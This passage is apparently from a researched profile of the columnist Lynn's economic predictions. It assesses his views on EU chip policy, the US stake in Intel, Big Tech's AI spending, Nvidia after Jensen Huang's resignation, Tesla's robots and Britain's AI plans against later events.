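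The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, largely confirmed the forecast in April 2025, finding that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20 per cent. The Commission itself expected a share of 11.7 per cent in 2030, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. The Act had taken two years to become law, so Lynn was right about the pace too. Intel abandoned the largest project, a factory in Germany, in July 2025, though the Taiwanese company TSMC and its partners are building one in Dresden.

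The auditors' explanation differed from Lynn's, however. He had expected Brussels to take control of its members' industrial policy and run it badly, whereas the auditors found that the Commission had too little control. It was responsible for only about 5 per cent of an expected €86bn of funding and had no power to coordinate what national governments and companies did with the rest.

Some of his evidence was also weak. He presented the Pfizer vaccine as proof of Europe's dependence on America, but the German company BioNTech had developed it. He wrote that the EU lacked the expertise to create a chip industry, though only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

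His hopes for Britain did worse. He wanted the government to fill the gap left by Europe with tax-free zones for chip plants, state aid for selected manufacturers and a research centre modelled on a new vaccine centre in Oxfordshire. The request for state aid was odd, because he wrote in the same column that industrial strategies almost always fail. The government sold the vaccine centre in 2022, before it had opened. In March 2026, Policy@Manchester (2026), the University of Manchester's policy unit, was still warning that British chip research depended on precarious, short-term project funding.

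### Intel

On 19 August 2025, while the Trump administration was negotiating for a tenth of the American chipmaker Intel, Lynn predicted in *Trump may regret investing in Intel microchips* that the stake would prove "a terrible deal". He agreed that America had good reason to want chip factories at home. But Nvidia and TSMC had overtaken Intel in technology, Intel's share price had halved in five years, and he thought the company was better at getting subsidies than at making chips.

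Most commentators disliked the idea. Ben Thompson, who supported it in Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, called his own a "rather lonely position".

The government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. They closed at a record $140.94 on 22 June 2026 (Phillips, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, 2026). They then fell sharply, including by nearly 29 per cent in one day in October, after a weak sales forecast exposed a slump in personal computers and Intel's difficulty in making enough server chips. Shareholders sued (Euronews, *Shareholders sue Intel after its shares plunge nearly 29%*, 2026). By midday on 4 December the price was $59.70 (International Business Times, *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*, 2026).

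At that price the stake was worth about $26bn, or 2.9 times its cost. The government bought at a discount, but an investor who paid the market price of about $25 when Lynn's column appeared would also have more than doubled their money. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 16 per cent over roughly the same period.

Intel's business also improved. Phillips reported that its data-centre revenue had risen 78 per cent in the latest quarter, and Moadel (2026), in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*, reported that its custom chip business had grown from $200m to more than $5bn. Lynn had not foreseen this, but few people had. His more basic mistake was not discussing what Intel was worth, since a company past its best can still be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough. He treated the fall in its shares as a reason not to buy, but it also meant that the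 price already reflected much of the bad news. He had been more careful about streaming, where he accepted that the content was valuable but objected to what people were paying for it.

He predicted Intel's future from its record, as he had done with the EU. This approach worked better for the EU because its institutions change slowly, while a chipmaker's sales can jump when customers suddenly need more processors.

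The terms were also better for taxpayers than Lynn expected. He knew that much of the money would come from existing grants, but he still wrote of Intel getting a large amount of extra cash. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, used court documents to explain that the whole $8.9bn came from grants Intel had already won. The government had been due to pay the money without getting any shares. Intel's directors thought the proposed terms were unattractive to the company, and a government lawyer warned them not to treat the offer as a negotiation. One shareholder is suing the board for giving in, and a hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

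The government's profit is unrealized until it sells the shares. Lynn set no date by which the deal would look terrible, so he could still be right if the shares fell below $20.47.

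## What has he written about artificial intelligence?

Lynn writes about artificial intelligence (AI) only occasionally, and mostly as a question for investors. Lists of his columns from The Spectator, The Spectator Australia and MoneyWeek cover much of the period from early 2024 to November 2026. Five of the 131 listed pieces are about AI or a company whose fortunes depend on it.

| Publication | Period | Columns listed | On AI or an AI company |
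|---|---|---|---|
| The Spectator | Spring 2024 | 18 | 2 |
| MoneyWeek | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 24 | 2 |
| The Spectator | May to June 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| The Spectator | Late summer 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| The Spectator Australia | February to July 2026 | 25 | 0 |
| MoneyWeek | Mid-2026 to November 2026 | 24 | 1 |

That is just under 4 per cent. The share rises to just over 5 per cent if it includes two 2025 columns that touch on AI, one about Intel's chips and the other about Tesla's robots. By comparison, five of the latest 24 headlines in MoneyWeek name Andy Burnham. The count leaves out the Telegraph, and there are gaps between the lists, so the true share could be higher or lower. Four of the five AI columns date from 2024, although companies have spent far more on AI since then.

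### Big Tech's spending

In April 2024 Meta raised its forecast for that year's capital spending to between $35bn and $40bn, largely because of AI. Its shares fell more than 10 per cent in a day. Lynn's column in The Spectator ran under the headline "Meta's AI investment plan has backfired on Zuckerberg". He began by mocking what the money would buy, such as software that would post a picture of your cat "even if you don't actually have a cat".

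The headline fairly described that day's trading, but the shares had recovered by early July. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2024, and it spent about $72bn in 2025. The cat pictures were also the least important part of the plan. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and it uses AI to choose which posts and adverts each person sees. Small improvements in those choices can bring in a lot of money without users noticing any new feature.

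A few months later Lynn made nearly the opposite complaint in a MoneyWeek column headed "Why are Big Tech companies moving away from AI?" Its summary asked why companies with billions in cash were not investing in it. In fact they were investing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending from $32bn in 2023 to more than $52bn in 2024, and Meta raised its from $28bn to $39bn. Lynn may have been thinking of the money they were giving back to shareholders, since both companies began paying dividends that year, but they could afford to do that and build data centres.

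Around the end of 2024 he wrote about how AI companies would make money. The idea of doing so through advertising "does not bode well", according to MoneyWeek's summary. This makes some sense, because a company that expected subscriptions to cover its enormous costs would have less need for adverts. But Google and Meta became two of the world's most profitable companies by selling advertising. Netflix resisted adverts for years, then introduced them in late 2022 and kept growing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began testing adverts in early 2026.

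Lynn also wrote two columns in 2024 about the American court ruling that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. In the second, he wondered what a broken-up Google would look like. In September 2025 the judge decided against breaking it up, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

He was more admiring of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In The Spectator in May 2024, he called its latest results "blockbuster" and wrote that its sales had more than doubled. Quarterly revenue had in fact more than tripled in a year, to $26bn. The article's headline was "Will Nvidia stock keep going up?", and the shares had roughly doubled by the end of October 2025.

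### Are bubbles always bad?

Many commentators have asked whether the AI investment boom, the surge of spending on chips, data centres and AI companies since late 2022, is a bubble. That would mean that share prices had risen beyond anything later earnings could justify. None of the listed headlines is about an AI bubble, and none names OpenAI or DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model helped knock 17 per cent off Nvidia's shares in one day in January 2025. (The Spectator lists skip that month.)

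His closest article to the subject is "The benefits of a stock bubble", which MoneyWeek published in early 2025. Its summary doesn't mention AI, but it cites the dotcom craze of the late 1990s as a bubble that did some good. In those years investors paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, but the cable remained, and its cheap capacity later helped businesses such as video streaming.

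This comparison only partly fits AI. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, while an AI chip can be outdated in a few years, so a crash would leave behind mainly buildings, power connections and research rather than useful machines. MoneyWeek's readers can take little comfort from the argument, because they would be among the investors taking the losses.

In spring 2022, when technology shares were falling, Lynn announced "dotcom bust 2.0" in MoneyWeek but saw a chance for canny investors to buy. Buying proved to be good advice, though the slump was much milder than the dotcom bust. In that earlier crash, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by almost 80 per cent and took 15 years to recover. In 2022 it fell by about another tenth after his column, but it recovered fully within two years and by the end of 2025 stood at roughly twice its level when he wrote. Much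 of that rise came from the AI boom, which began after his column.

### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent one inside and outside the company. It also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones.

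Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that the resignation followed a two-week "spy and affairs scandal". According to Pearlman (2026) in *Nvidia Without Huang*, the press had reported on a relationship with a reputed spy and then on one with a subordinate. Ploog (2026), who considered the market mistaken, wrote in the Swedish commentary *Börsen har fel om Nvidia* that Nvidia's shares fell more than 14 per cent on the news of his departure.

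Eight days after the announcement, Lynn (2026) also took the more hopeful view in *Why Nvidia can thrive without Jensen Huang*. According to MoneyWeek's summary, Nvidia "could become a better long-term investment" without Huang. This goes further than the headline, since a company can thrive and still be a poor investment for anyone who paid too much for its shares.

The position is slightly surprising for Lynn, who in his first book attributed the success of Merck and Glaxo largely to the personalities of their chief executives. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, the summary of another MoneyWeek column ended with "Long live the Technokings!", a play on Musk's official title at Tesla.

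Other writers reached similar conclusions to Lynn's for their own reasons. Pearlman argued that CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, protects the company from competitors better than Huang did. Programs written for CUDA have to be adapted and tested again before they can run on a rival's chip, which takes time and money whoever runs Nvidia. Pearlman also pointed to Apple, which prospered under Tim Cook, a specialist in supply chains, after Steve Jobs died in 2011, although many people had expected it to decline. The comparison makes Nvidia's position look slightly better than it was, because Cook had already stood in for Jobs during his illnesses and become chief executive before Jobs died, whereas Nvidia had to start a search.

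In *Please stop with the myth of the ‘indispensable tech CEO’*, Ulanoff (2026) objected to calls for Huang's return and thought that no technology boss was irreplaceable. In *No Leather Jacket Required*, Patience (2026) suggested that Nvidia and the rest of the industry might be better off.

There is a serious case against this. Dan Ives, an analyst known for his enthusiasm about technology shares, reckoned that Nvidia would be worth 25 to 30 per cent less without Huang, according to The Irish Times' *An affair, a superstar chief executive and Nvidia’s key-man risk* (2026). Companies whose chief executives left over their personal conduct often did worse than the market for a year, according to research cited in CBS News' *Nvidia could struggle to regain investor trust, other CEO scandals suggest*. Hindustan Times' *Can Nvidia Thrive Without Jensen Huang?* (2026) pointed out that much also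 depends on the board avoiding the usual mistakes in choosing a successor.

Suppose a share was correctly priced at $100 before Huang resigned and then fell to $86. If Ives is right, it is now worth $70 to $75, and anyone buying at $86 pays 15 to 23 per cent too much. If Huang's departure makes no lasting difference, that buyer gets a share worth $100 for $86. Nvidia could therefore be a better investment than before because it is cheaper, even if it is no better run.

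Lynn's view and the research reported by CBS News could both prove right, because he was writing about the long term and the research covers a year. His column is little more than two weeks old, so it is too early to test his view.

### Tesla's robots

In September 2025 Elon Musk spent $1bn of his own money on Tesla shares. Lynn thought Tesla's car business looked poor, because Chinese competitors were better and cheaper and Musk's politics had damaged the brand. He wrote in The Spectator that the purchase "only makes sense as a bet on its robotics unit", and that the bet was very risky.

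Musk had given him good reason to think so. Earlier that month Musk had predicted that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla was developing, would eventually account for about 80 per cent of the company's value. In January 2026 he announced that Tesla would stop making two of its older car models and use the factory space for Optimus. Tesla's driverless taxis, another AI project, might also have attracted him. They had begun carrying passengers in Texas in June 2025.

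The purchase was small for Musk, although the column's headline called it "a big gamble". Lynn put Musk's stake at 15 per cent, which was then worth about $200bn, so another $1bn made it 0.5 per cent larger. The purchase probably mattered more as a signal to other shareholders, whom the board was asking to approve a pay deal for Musk worth up to $1tn. They approved the deal in November.

Lynn had already been gloomy about Tesla in April 2024, when he wrote in The Spectator that Musk didn't know how to turn the company around. The shares were then at about $145, and they had reached almost $400 when Musk's purchase became public. Lynn had a point about car sales, which fell in both 2024 and 2025. But investors were increasingly valuing Tesla for its robots and self-driving software, so the shares could rise anyway.

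He was more sympathetic to companies that stayed out of such projects. He supported Apple's decision in early 2024 to abandon its plan for an electric, partly self-driving car.

### Britain's plans for AI

In January 2025, the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Ministers promised to act on all 50 of his recommendations. He recommended increasing the country's publicly funded computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030 and creating AI growth zones, where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections more quickly.

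American companies announced large investments in Britain during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. Microsoft promised $30bn (£22bn) over four years, about half for building and equipment and the rest for running its British operations. Google promised £5bn over two years. The two governments also signed an agreement to cooperate on technology.

None of Lynn's listed columns is about the action plan, but he mentioned the investments in The Spectator that week. He joked that Google's £5bn presumably meant sending robots to the British Library to copy everything in it, and that McDonald's might announce a food court on the A30. The first joke is not evidence of his view on copyright. He argued that the announcements were a distraction from steel, on which he expected no progress.

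He was right about steel. That same week, the governments shelved a plan to remove the 25 per cent American tariff on British steel. In December 2025 American officials suspended the technology agreement because they were dissatisfied with wider trade talks, which supports his view that trade was the more important problem. The companies' own investments were separate from that agreement. Microsoft had chosen Nscale, a young British data-centre company, as its partner for a supercomputer in Essex. By November 2026, according to Patience, Nscale was having a difficult week, and data-centre companies that Nvidia had helped finance were finding it harder to raise money.

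Lynn also opened a column about overpriced coffee with a passing remark that Britain doesn't lead the world in AI. The United States and China are indeed well ahead, but he was only setting up a joke about the one industry in which Britain did excel.

His other columns on British technology are mostly about the state's role. In early 2022 he compared a state-backed battery factory to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that cost British and French taxpayers a great deal of money. MoneyWeek added in its summary that officials had a poor record of picking winners. The government had just promised support to Britishvolt, a start-up planning a huge battery plant in Northumberland. Britishvolt collapsed a year later, before meeting the conditions for receiving the money.

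Lynn would not necessarily oppose AI growth zones, which rely more on faster permissions than on subsidies and are rather similar to the tax-free zones for chip plants he proposed in 2021. In 2022 he warned in MoneyWeek that EU politicians were making Europe hostile to big technology companies, so he would probably expect light regulation to attract them to Britain.

Lynn's writing on energy is more directly linked to artificial intelligence. When a South Yorkshire steelmaker collapsed in August 2025, he blamed the government's net-zero targets in The Spectator. Earlier that year, MoneyWeek introduced another of his columns with a joke about "punishingly expensive lights". British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, which matters to data centres because they use so much power. In November 2025 the government announced electricity discounts for data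 centres in growth zones in Scotland and northern England, an admission that high prices might otherwise keep them away.

Lynn has discussed the British chip designer Arm mainly as a loss to the London stock market. Arm's designs are in nearly all smartphones and a growing number of AI data centres, but he mentioned it in The Spectator in September 2025 because it had chosen to list its shares in New York.

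He has also complained about automation that the government already runs. After the electronic passport gates at British airports failed in May 2024, he wrote in The Spectator that the outages were an embarrassment. The gates use facial recognition, a form of AI, but this fault was in the computer network.

### Prices and jobs

Lynn has written about software that helps companies charge more. In spring 2022 he argued in MoneyWeek that new technology would push up inflation by making it easier to "sneak through price rises". A shop with paper labels has to change each one by hand, and customers see the new price beside the old ones. An online seller can change thousands of prices in a moment, or charge more when demand is high. Earlier that year, though, Lynn had written that companies couldn't get through inflation by raising prices.

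In a June 2026 column for The Spectator Australia, he sided with easyJet but mentioned the "ferocity" with which its algorithm gets extra money out of passengers. He was harsher on Apple in a column later that year, calling its price rises "iFlation", which he thought was bad for capitalism. AI data centres have bought so many memory chips since late 2025 that phone and computer makers have had to pay much more for theirs, but MoneyWeek's summary of the column doesn't connect this with Apple's prices.

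His most relevant column on employment came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to MoneyWeek's summary, he said staff shortages would not end soon and "labour-lite" businesses, which could manage without a big workforce, would thrive. The shortages did get worse at first, and vacancies in Britain reached a record of about 1.3 million in spring 2022. But by mid-2025 vacancies had fallen to little more than 700,000, and unemployment passed 5 per cent later that year.

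The second half of his prediction has held up better, though the reasons have changed. Lynn was writing about companies that couldn't find workers, whereas the worry about AI is that companies will no longer want them. The government gave companies another reason to hire fewer people in April 2025, when it raised employers' national insurance, a tax on wages. Few businesses are as labour-lite as Nvidia, which had about 36,000 employees and revenue of $130bn in the year to January 2025. That is about $3.6m per employee, compared with about £200,000 at the supermarket chain Tesco.

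He has not made that connection in any of the later columns listed. In late 2026 he warned that Burnham's plan to make employers publish salaries would "kill jobs", as a MoneyWeek headline put it. None of the listed headlines or summaries concerns AI safety or the risk of an AI catastrophe.
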